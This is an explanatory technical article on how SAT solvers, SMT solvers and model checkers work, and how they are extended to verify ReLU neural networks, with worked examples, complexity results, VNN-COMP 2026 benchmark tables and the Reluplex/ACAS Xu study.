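# Computation engines for verifying AI systems: SAT, SMT and model checking in mixed discrete and continuous spaces

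## What do SAT solvers, SMT solvers and model checkers do?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Three kinds of search program, or engine, do much of the work: Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers and model checkers. Researchers refined all three on circuits and conventional software. Verifying systems that contain neural networks involves different questions, and researchers have had to extend the engines or build new ones.

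### The question and an example

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version July 2016) describes verification as taking three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier answers "yes" if S satisfies Φ when operating in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, an execution that breaks Φ. Some tools also attach a proof to a "yes".

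The later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* uses an automated emergency braking system as its example. A camera films the road ahead, and a deep neural network detects and classifies the objects in each image. A controller uses the car's velocity and its distance to an obstacle to regulate acceleration and braking. The car's motion changes what the camera films next, so the parts form a closed loop. S is this loop of camera, network, controller and car. E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians, the objects on the road and the driver inside the car. Φ is the requirement that the moving car keep a safe distance from everything else.

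A verdict holds only for the S and E given to the verifier. This limitation matters little for a device driver, which interacts with its surroundings through a well-defined interface, but it matters a lot for a car in city traffic. The proof does not cover any behaviour on real roads that E leaves out, yet if E allows every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports crashes that would not happen on a real road.

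### SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and decides whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. Its input is normally a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. To check a circuit, an engineer encodes the circuit and the negation of the desired property as one formula. A satisfying assignment then describes a violation of the property, and "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists.

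A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them one by one soon becomes hopeless. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, date to the mid-1990s. A formula with two variables and four clauses is enough to show the steps:

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or not x2)

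Nothing forces a value at the start, so the solver guesses that x1 is false. Only x2 can now make the clause (x1 or x2) true, so x2 must be true. This kind of forced step is called unit propagation. But these values make the clause (x1 or not x2) false, so the solver has a conflict.

The solver now works out what caused the conflict. The clause (x1 or x2) forced x2 to be true, which made (x1 or not x2) fail. The solver combines these two clauses and cancels x2 against its negation, which leaves the one-literal clause (x1). Logicians call this operation resolution, and its result follows from the two clauses whatever the guess. The solver adds (x1) to the formula, withdraws the guess and sets x1 to true. Then (not x1 or x2) forces x2 to be true, and (not x1 or not x2) fails. This conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

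With two variables the learned clause saves no work, since plain backtracking would also have tried x1 true next, but learning helps in longer searches. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which a conflict appears right after the fifth guess. The solver analyses the conflict and finds that two facts are enough to cause it: x4 is true, which follows from the latest guesses, and x21 is false, which was the second guess. It learns the clause (not x4 or x21) and jumps back to the second guess, keeping it and dropping the three later ones. The new clause immediately forces x4 to be false. A solver without learning would only have flipped the fifth guess, and it could have run into the same pair of facts many times in other parts of the search.

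Adding learned clauses never changes whether the formula is satisfiable, because each one follows by resolution from existing clauses. Practical solvers also restart the search occasionally while keeping learned clauses, delete some of those clauses to save memory, and pick the next variable using rules that take little compute and account for earlier conflicts. Teaching material for the University of Washington's *CDCL* unit in 2026 still describes the basic method as central to every modern SAT solver.

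### SMT solvers

A braking controller compares numbers, such as speeds and distances. A SAT solver can work with fixed-precision numbers encoded as strings of bits, but the formulas grow large, and real numbers cannot be encoded this way. An SMT solver accepts formulas whose basic statements are constraints in some theory, such as linear inequalities over the reals. Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, concentrate on the "lazy" approach, which most SMT solvers use. It combines a SAT solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", with a theory solver, which only has to decide whether all the constraints in a plain list can be true at once.

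Take these two lines, both of which must hold:

x ≥ 3 or y ≥ 3

x + y ≤ 2 and x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The SMT solver first replaces every inequality with a Boolean variable: a for x ≥ 3, b for y ≥ 3, c for x + y ≤ 2, d for x ≥ 0 and e for y ≥ 0. The SAT solver then works only with the formula (a or b) and c and d and e. Suppose it makes every variable true except b. The theory solver translates this assignment back into inequalities and finds a contradiction, because x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 0 imply x + y ≥ 3, while c means x + y ≤ 2. It identifies a, c and e as the source of the conflict, and the SAT solver receives a new clause, (not a or not c or not e).

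The next proposal must make a false and b true. It fails for the symmetric reason, and the theory solver's report becomes the clause (not b or not c or not d). Since c, d and e must be true, a and b must now both be false, which violates (a or b). The SAT solver has no proposals left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If the 2 were a 4, the theory solver would have accepted the first proposal and returned numbers that satisfy it, such as x = 3 and y = 0.

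A simple way to find the contradiction is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which eliminates a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 2 − x give x ≤ 2, which contradicts x ≥ 3. But each elimination can produce a quadratic number of new constraints, and Barrett and Tinelli report that solvers tend to use versions of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear optimisation, instead.

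In the architecture called DPLL(T), the SAT solver and the theory solver work together more closely than in the example. The theory solver checks partial proposals while the SAT solver is still building them, and it can pass on inequalities that must follow, so the SAT solver doesn't have to guess them. Its conflict reports are also more useful when they are short, because a report that lists three inequalities out of a thousand rules out a huge number of future proposals, while one that repeats the entire proposal rules out only that proposal.

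How well this works depends on the theory. Linear arithmetic over the reals has efficient procedures. If variables can be multiplied together, the problem is still decidable over the reals, but Barrett and Tinelli note that procedures for the full theory have traditionally been too slow for practical use. Over the integers, multiplication makes the problem undecidable, which means no program can settle every case.

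### Model checkers

SAT and SMT solvers answer questions about a single formula, but a braking system changes over time. A model checker works with states, a set of initial states and a transition relation that specifies which state can follow which. For safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, the generic algorithm in *SAT-based Model-Checking* (Biere, 2011) generates the reachable states step by step, checks each new one against the property, and stops when no new ones appear. Biere's example is a crossing with two traffic lights. Each light has three colours, which makes nine combinations, and the one with both lights green is not reachable.

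Nine states are easy to list, but a circuit with a few hundred bits of memory has far too many, and a system with real-valued speeds has infinitely many. Model checkers therefore describe sets of states with formulas and use a SAT or SMT solver to search them.

In a simplified version of the braking car example, the car is d metres from an obstacle. In each time step it moves v metres, where v is a whole number, and then v decreases by 1, until the car stops. The property P is d > 0.

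Bounded model checking looks for a violation after exactly k steps. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, one for each moment, and links them in a formula:

I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and … and T(s(k−1), sk) and not P(sk)

Here I describes the initial states and T the transitions. If the formula is satisfiable, the satisfying values describe an execution that ends in a violation. If it is unsatisfiable, the model checker increases k and checks the new formula. Suppose the car starts with d = 5 and v = 3. The formulas for k = 0 and k = 1 are unsatisfiable because the distance is 5 metres at k = 0 and 2 metres at k = 1. At k = 2 the distance is 0, so the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns the crash as a counterexample.

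The method dates from 1999, and the citation for the 2018 Computer Aided Verification Award, reproduced in lecture slides from TU Graz (2022), credits it with increasing the capabilities of model checkers by orders of magnitude. However, it can establish correctness only when we know how large k has to be. The toy car, starting from d = 10 and v = 3, stops after three steps with 4 metres to spare, so k = 3 covers everything that can happen. A controller that runs for hours has no such bound.

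An inductive invariant avoids the bound. It is a condition that holds in every initial state and that no transition can break, so it always holds. The solver needs only two short queries to check this: whether an initial state can violate the condition, and whether one step can lead from a state that satisfies it to one that does not. However, some true properties are not inductive. A car that starts at d = 10 with v = 3 never hits the obstacle, but the condition d > 0 fails the second query because a car at d = 1 with v = 3 satisfies the condition and crashes in the next step. The car never reaches that state in this system, but the query does not exclude it.

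A stronger condition solves this. The car needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop, so we require d > v(v + 1)/2. This holds at the start, since 10 > 6. After one step the distance is d − v, which exceeds v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2, the stopping distance at the new speed v − 1. A stationary car stays where it is. The condition is therefore inductive and implies d > 0, so the toy car is always safe.

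Finding such a condition takes insight, and much research in model checking aims to automate it. One method, k-induction, keeps the original property but assumes that it has held for k + 1 states in a row, then checks whether the next state can violate it. If the toy car's speed can never exceed 3, then k = 3 suffices, because four safe states followed by a crash would require a speed of at least 4 in the first of those states. The bounded formulas up to k = 3 must also be unsatisfiable, and they are. With no limit on speed, k-induction on d > 0 fails for every k, because a fast enough car can pass through any number of safe states before crashing.

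Barrett and Tinelli describe two further methods. Interpolation uses by-products of unsatisfiability proofs to build up a formula that covers all reachable states. Predicate abstraction replaces conditions in a program with true-or-false variables, checks the resulting finite system exhaustively, and refines it whenever a reported error cannot occur in the real program.

### Sound, complete, and the networks in question

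A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. CDCL is both sound and complete. K-induction is sound but not complete, as the car without a speed limit shows, because the method runs forever without confirming a true property. Later engines for AI systems often give up completeness for speed, and some give up soundness too.

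Most of those engines work on feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

z = W·h + b, then h′ = max(0, z)

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer usually leaves it out. Training sets W and b, which stay fixed during verification. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the inputs (3, 1) into 4. With the inputs (1, 3), the sum is −2, so the output is 0.

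A typical property of a network is that its output satisfies some inequality for every input in a region. For example, no slight change in brightness should make the detector miss the car in front. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic can take this question directly as input, because the sum z is linear and the ReLU is a choice between two linear cases: either z ≥ 0 and h′ = z, or z < 0 and h′ = 0. The problem is hard because a network contains so many of these choices.

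### The argument for a new class of engines

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry credit the success of formal methods in hardware and software to advances in the underlying computation engines. They argue that AI systems need new engines for training, testing, design and verification because they differ in scale, in the complexity of their environments and in the kind of requirements people place on them. The networks their group used in versions of the braking example had up to 60 million parameters. The inputs to these networks included both discrete and continuous variables, whereas a digital circuit has only Boolean ones.

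Dataset design is one of three demands that verifying AI systems places on these engines. Engines already generate test inputs for circuits by solving constraints, and a single input that triggers a bug is enough. Training data for a braking system, however, has to satisfy constraints as a collection. Each traffic scene must be physically possible and look like something a real camera would record, and the scenes together must follow a suitable distribution and be diverse enough for the network to learn from. An ordinary SAT solver gives no control over which of many solutions it returns. Proposed alternatives use randomised methods, in particular control improvisation, where a generator must obey a hard constraint on what is legal, a soft constraint on similarity to real examples, and a requirement on the randomness of its output.

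Quantitative verification is another. Engineers have to model the braking system as a hybrid system, which combines discrete modes with continuous motion, and they may need probabilistic models of the people around it. They want to know how likely a collision is or how much distance remains, but most existing engines return only yes or no. Even for linear hybrid systems, no algorithm can decide in general whether the system can reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues concluded in 2017 that one must either find tractable classes of problems or settle for incomplete or unsound methods. They favoured treating verification as optimisation, which means running simulations, measuring how close each one comes to a violation, and steering the next one closer.

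The later revision adds a demand for compositional reasoning to the 2017 version's engine section. Engineers verify large programs in parts. Each part has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees, and the contracts together imply the property of the whole. This method fails for the neural detector, which has no contract because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian is. The paper suggests working backwards from the safe-distance property to find out what the detector must get right, and in which situations.

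This position paper argues from the structure of the problem and reports no experiment measuring where existing solvers fail. The case for compositional reasoning seems the hardest to dispute, since a faster solver would not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. The case for using formal methods to design datasets is weaker, because one could also sample scenes at random and discard the illegal ones. How well that works depends on how rare the legal and useful scenes are. The group has since built tools for its own research programme. UC Berkeley lists Scenic, a probabilistic programming language that generates scenes under constraints, and VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by varying meaningful quantities such as positions and colours, with case studies on aircraft taxiing and autonomous cars.

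*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* discusses the number of parameters in a network mainly under modelling, as a reason to replace large networks with simpler abstractions before running any engine. It does not list the number of parameters as a separate problem among the three demands. Much of the later research analysed the network directly, starting with the two linear cases of each ReLU.

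## Why are neural networks hard for these engines?

Neural networks are hard for these engines partly because of their size, but more because of their arithmetic and their ReLUs. If the camera in the braking system delivers colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 8 bits for each of the three colour channels, a SAT solver needs 1000 × 600 × 3 × 8 = 14.4 million Boolean variables for a single image. SAT solvers already handle some circuit formulas with millions of variables, so size alone can't explain the difficulty.

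### Arithmetic on bits

An engineer can express a neuron's weighted sum for a SAT solver by building it from full adders, small circuits that add three bits and output a sum bit and a carry bit. The usual encoding of a full adder uses two new variables and 14 clauses. Multiplying an 8-bit colour value by a fixed 8-bit weight takes roughly 24 full adders if half of the weight's bits are ones, and adding the product to a running total takes about 16 more. A neuron connected to all 1.8 million colour values would therefore need about 72 million full adders, or 144 million variables and a billion clauses. Most image networks connect each neuron only to a small patch of the image, but they have very many neurons.

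A solver can fail on much smaller formulas if they contain multiplication. A formula stating that two unknown 1024-bit numbers multiply to a given 2048-bit number has only about three million variables, yet a solver that routinely solved such formulas would break widely used RSA encryption. Network verification is easier because the weights are fixed, but its long sums still hinder unit propagation. A full adder's sum bit is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, so propagation can't derive it from the inputs until all three have values.

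Bits are also a poor way to express ranges. If a pixel's brightness is either 127 or 128, we know it almost exactly. But in binary these numbers are 01111111 and 10000000, so the solver can't fix any of the eight bits.

Solvers that work with real numbers avoid both problems. If a network's only activation function is the identity, which passes its input on unchanged, verification reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. Verifying such a network, with millions of weights but no ReLUs, would be a large problem, but the difficulty would not grow exponentially with the network's size.

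### ReLUs and the number of cases

Each ReLU is either on or off. If all its possible inputs have the same sign, only one case is possible. Otherwise the neuron is unstable and the verifier has to consider both cases, so n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) note in *SART* that SMT solvers, mixed-integer linear programming and branch and bound all use one binary variable per unstable neuron. Mixed-integer linear programming is linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and discards those that a bound already settles.

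A cleverer algorithm might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Xu and colleagues credit the 2017 paper on Reluplex, a verifier by Guy Katz and colleagues, with the first proof that ReLU verification is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

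The proof translates 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three literals per clause, into a question about a network. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives a compact version with one hidden layer and one output. Each Boolean variable becomes a real input x between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A literal has the value x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. The output is the sum, over all variables, of

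max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5)

minus the sum, over all clauses, of

max(0, 1 − (sum of the clause's three literals))

The two ReLUs for a variable add up to the distance between x and 0.5, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. With such inputs, a clause's ReLU gives 0 if at least one literal is true and 1 if all three are false. So for a formula with n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Deciding whether the output can reach n/2 therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The translation needs only 2n + m ReLUs for a formula with n variables and m clauses. In the other direction, linear programming can quickly check a proposed activation pattern, because the network is linear within it.

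The construction also works for the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the explanation of CDCL, though its clauses have only two literals. It gives a network with two inputs and eight ReLUs, whose output simplifies to

|x1 − 0.5| + |x2 − 0.5| − |x1 + x2 − 1| − |x1 − x2|

The formula would be satisfiable if the output could reach 1. Let a and b be the distances of x1 and x2 from 0.5. The last two terms subtract twice the larger distance, so the output is −|a − b|, which never exceeds 0.

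Eight ReLUs allow 2⁸ = 256 activation patterns, but only eight occur here. The ReLUs switch along four lines through the centre of the input square, which divide it into eight triangles with one pattern each. Networks with few inputs typically have far fewer patterns than the maximum of 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. A single layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 patterns with two inputs, but can have all 2¹⁰⁰ with 100 inputs. A verifier that tracks which patterns are possible can therefore have far fewer than 2ⁿ cases to check.

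Later papers show that verification stays hard in the worst case even when the network is very simple or the input region is small. The 3-SAT construction already shows this for networks with one hidden layer, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem stays NP-hard when each ReLU has at most one non-zero input. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a bound on one output of a one-hidden-layer network is coNP-hard on any region that contains an open set, however small. (coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions about whether something holds for every input.) *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several common robustness questions about ReLU networks are coNP-complete.

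Narrow networks are hard to verify too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with a single real input between 0 and 1 and only a few neurons per layer, but any number of layers. It proves that verification is NP-complete at width 4 and takes polynomial time at width 1, while widths 2 and 3 remain open. Earlier proofs used at least one neuron per Boolean variable, which isn't possible here, so the whole assignment has to fit into one number. Bournez and colleagues write that number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and a ReLU network's output is continuous. Using the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between valid codes, where the output can change gradually from one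 value to the other. An extra subnetwork of width 2 detects inputs that are not close to a valid code.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that these constructions survive random noise in the weights, so the randomness in trained weights is no reason to expect trained networks to avoid them. Its networks encode formulas where either all clauses can hold together or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them, so the gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses.

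A better encoding can remove some of the cases. To find the largest output of the two-input network, a solver can replace each clause's ReLU with a new variable t that must be at least 0 and at least z, the ReLU's input. The output subtracts t, so maximizing the output makes t as small as possible, and t equals max(0, z) without a case split. The output adds the four ReLUs that check the truth values, so the same replacement would make t as large as possible, and these four of the eight ReLUs still need a split. For the smallest output, the other four need a split instead. Xu and colleagues use this idea to halve the total number of binary variables needed for the last layer when computing both the largest and smallest outputs. They prove that no such saving is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. On their benchmarks, the new encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared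 with the standard mixed-integer encoding.

Some practical evidence also suggests that the number of unstable neurons matters in itself. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function, which makes the property harder to verify. Two tools solved all 120 instances, a mix of original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that never splits cases, solved 52.

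NP-completeness cannot fully explain the difficulty, because SAT is also NP-complete and SAT solvers still do well on large circuits. They succeed because propagation takes little computation and each conflict yields information that the solver can use in the rest of the search. Both advantages shrink when a numerical solver takes over.

### What linear inequalities miss

A common way to handle a hard problem is to solve a relaxation, an easier problem that contains every solution of the original and perhaps others. For a Boolean formula, the natural relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1 and turns each clause into a linear inequality. The four-clause formula becomes:

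x1 + x2 ≥ 1

(1 − x1) + x2 ≥ 1

x1 + (1 − x2) ≥ 1

(1 − x1) + (1 − x2) ≥ 1

With x1 = x2 = 0.5, every left-hand side equals 1, so a linear programming solver finds a solution to the relaxation even though the formula has none. Setting every variable to 0.5 satisfies the relaxation of any formula whose clauses all have two or more literals.

Even after some variables have been guessed, the linear program finds a contradiction exactly when unit propagation would, but with far more computation. Suppose unit propagation has run after a guess without finding a conflict. Every clause that doesn't yet hold then has at least two unassigned literals, so setting all unassigned variables to 0.5 satisfies the inequalities for those clauses.

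The two-input network has the same weakness. Many verifiers relax an unstable ReLU by allowing any output between the true curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the four ReLUs that check truth values each receive 0 and should output 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25. These outputs add up to the target of 1, so a verifier using this relaxation cannot rule out an output of 1, although the true maximum is 0. Splitting the problem once, into x1 ≤ 0.5 and x1 ≥ 0.5, lowers the relaxed maximum to 0.5 in both cases and completes the proof. Larger formulas can need an enormous number of splits.

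### Conflicts that exclude little

CDCL works best when a few facts can explain a conflict. In a network, a bound usually fails because of a sum over many neurons. Suppose the last layer adds up ten ReLUs, each of which outputs at most 1, and we want to know whether the total can reach 5.5. If any five ReLUs are off, the total can't reach 5.5. A theory solver that finds five off can therefore return a clause requiring at least one of those five to be on.

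This clause excludes one in 32 activation patterns. But there are 252 ways to choose five ReLUs out of ten, and each choice needs its own clause. With 20 ReLUs and a target of 10.5, the number rises to 184,756. A single linear inequality requiring at least six of the ten ReLUs to be on could replace all 252 clauses, but a standard SAT solver cannot learn it because it is not a clause.

In a deep network, a bound on the output can depend on every earlier decision about which ReLUs are on, so the easiest explanation of a conflict to produce lists all of those decisions and excludes only the case just checked. The verifier can try to shorten the list by dropping decisions and computing the bound again, but this takes time. Measuring how much this matters would require running one verifier with and without clause learning on the same networks. VNN-COMP compares whole tools that differ in many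 other ways, so its results give only indirect evidence.

### The SAT ReLU benchmark

One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes Boolean formulas in ReLU networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed it, mainly to catch bugs, since the right answers are known in advance. It contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, each with 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses.

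Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, and two outputs, unlike the single-output construction. The first output reaches 1 for a satisfying assignment, and the second becomes positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and keep the second at 0 or below. Finding one therefore means finding a satisfying assignment, and proving the property means showing the formula is unsatisfiable. The total time budget is about 100 seconds per formula.

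Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable, proven (of 50) | Satisfiable, solved (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
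| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Finding satisfying assignments was much easier than proving that none exist. ACT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox solved nearly all of the satisfiable formulas, but together they proved only one formula unsatisfiable. SobolBox's special search mode for binary inputs never attempts a proof. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

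SuperSimple's 31 proofs look suspicious. The tool computes bounds without splitting cases, and setting every input to 0.5 satisfies every three-literal clause. In exact arithmetic, its bounds should therefore never rule out a solution. But they can fall exactly on the threshold, where a rounding error determines the result. That would explain the 31 proofs and many of the 14 penalties.

NeuralSAT is the only tool whose description mentions CDCL. It solved every formula, but so did three tools that rely mainly on bound propagation and branch and bound, and CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas by enclosing sets of outputs and splitting inputs and neurons. Clause learning is therefore not necessary for formulas this small. A modern SAT solver typically solves a random formula with 100 variables in well under a second. The benchmark shows that good network verifiers can do some Boolean reasoning,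 but not how they would perform on the much larger formulas that SAT solvers routinely handle.

### Binarised networks

Another approach is to change the network to suit the solver. In a binarised network, weights and activations are restricted to −1 and +1, which a SAT solver can represent with one variable each. Multiplication then becomes a test of whether two signs agree, and the neuron only has to count agreements. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs +1 if at least two of the literals x1, not x2 and x3 are true. Three clauses express this condition exactly:

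(x1 or not x2) and (x1 or x3) and (not x2 or x3)

No relaxation is necessary and no rounding errors occur. The solver must still count, though, and for neurons with hundreds of inputs it needs auxiliary variables to track the count. The problem remains NP-hard in general.

VNN-COMP 2026 included three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. One is purely binary, and the other two also have up to 2,368 real-valued parameters from a normalisation step. Each of the 45 instances tests whether small changes to an image's pixels can change the network's classification. Tools had up to 480 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 instances, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in one, but no tool proved for any instance that the classification would stay the same.

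These tools are general network verifiers, so we can't infer from their failure how a dedicated SAT encoding would perform. Some of the remaining instances may also have undiscovered counterexamples. But the result shows that a network with one-bit weights can be very hard to verify, even if each neuron has a simple logical description. The purely binary network was also less accurate. It classified 81.5% of the German test images correctly, while the other two networks reached 95.3% and 96.5%, though they used larger images.

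### Discrete inputs

Even an ordinary network may have discrete inputs. Suppose the braking controller receives the road condition as dry, wet or icy. Engineers usually encode this as three inputs, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0. If a verifier lets each input vary between 0 and 1, it will also check a road that is half dry and half icy, or one that is all three at once. A proof that covers these extra inputs still holds for the real ones, but a counterexample may be an input that the encoding never produces.

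The verifier can check each category separately. This is simple with three road conditions, but the number of checks grows quickly with more features. Ten features with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and the verifier must check each one over the continuous inputs, such as speed. Alternatively, it can add constraints that force the inputs to be 0 or 1, as the SAT ReLU benchmark does, but then it must search over Boolean values again.

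Text has the same problem on a larger scale. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids checking them one by one. Its sentences include questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. Each sentence has variants made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate model converts every variant into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of a sentence's variants.

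Enclosing the embeddings of the generated sentence variants in a box turns a discrete problem into a continuous one that current tools handle well. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But a box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most points inside it probably don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any text. The 418 proofs cover all the generated variants, but they would not apply to a new paraphrase whose embedding fell outside the box.

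## How were SMT solvers extended to neural networks?

An SMT solver can check a ReLU network once each ReLU has become a choice between two linear cases. If the network is small, we can go through the cases by hand. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

y = max(0, h1) + max(0, h2)

The property to check is y ≤ 2.5. Two ReLUs allow four activation patterns. Within each pattern y is linear, and so are the conditions on h1 and h2, so a linear program finds the largest output:

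| h1 | h2 | y within the pattern | Largest y | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 | x1 = 1, any x2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 | x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

The maximum is 2, so the property holds. h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but not for the same input, because h1 + h2 = 2·x1. Bounding them separately only shows that y ≤ 4, which isn't enough to prove the property.

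A general SMT solver also works through the patterns, and in the worst case it has to consider all 2ⁿ patterns of n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happens in practice too, so the approach only works for very small networks.

### Reluplex

The Reluplex verifier delays deciding whether each neuron is on or off for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, which SMT solvers already use for linear constraints. Simplex assigns values to the variables that satisfy all the equations, but some values may lie outside their bounds. It then moves one of these variables back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. Often it must first pivot, which means rearranging the equations so that it can change the variable directly. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to bring it back, the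 constraints have no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, an input h and an output f, and temporarily allows f to differ from max(0, h). Once all the linear constraints hold, it looks for a pair that still differs and repairs it by changing h or f. This may push another variable out of bounds, and simplex must then bring it back.

Suppose we ask whether the small network's output can reach 1.5. One possible run looks like this:

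| Step | x1 | x2 | h1 | f1 | h2 | f2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise f1 so that y reaches 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise h1 to match f1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bring x1 back within its bounds | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Raise f2 to match h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

All the constraints now hold, and the input (1, 0.5) gives an output of 2. Reluplex found this input without splitting the problem into cases.

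Repairs can also undo one another, so the search might never end. Katz and colleagues therefore count the repairs to each ReLU and, after the fifth, split the search into two branches, with the ReLU on in one and off in the other. Splitting guarantees that the search ends and makes the method complete.

Reluplex also derives tighter bounds during the search, which can show whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. For the original property, the verifier looks for an input with y ≥ 2.5. Since f2 is at most 2, f1 must be at least 0.5. A positive output means that the first ReLU is on, so f1 = h1, and the same argument gives f2 = h2. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no such input exists. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others in this way.

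### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories are "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The rules filled a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which the developers replaced with neural networks that take up less than 3 MB. They trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Two of the system's seven inputs are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The developers divided these two into discrete values and trained a separate network for each combination, so each network has only the five continuous inputs and the verifier never has to handle discrete and continuous inputs together.

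Reluplex answered all eight of a set of simple questions about two of the networks, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each, well within the four-hour limit per question. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat answered two each, CVC4 and Z3 none, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, three. Reluplex differs from the SMT solvers in its arithmetic as well as in its direct support for ReLUs. They compute with exact fractions, while Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, which are faster but can introduce rounding errors.

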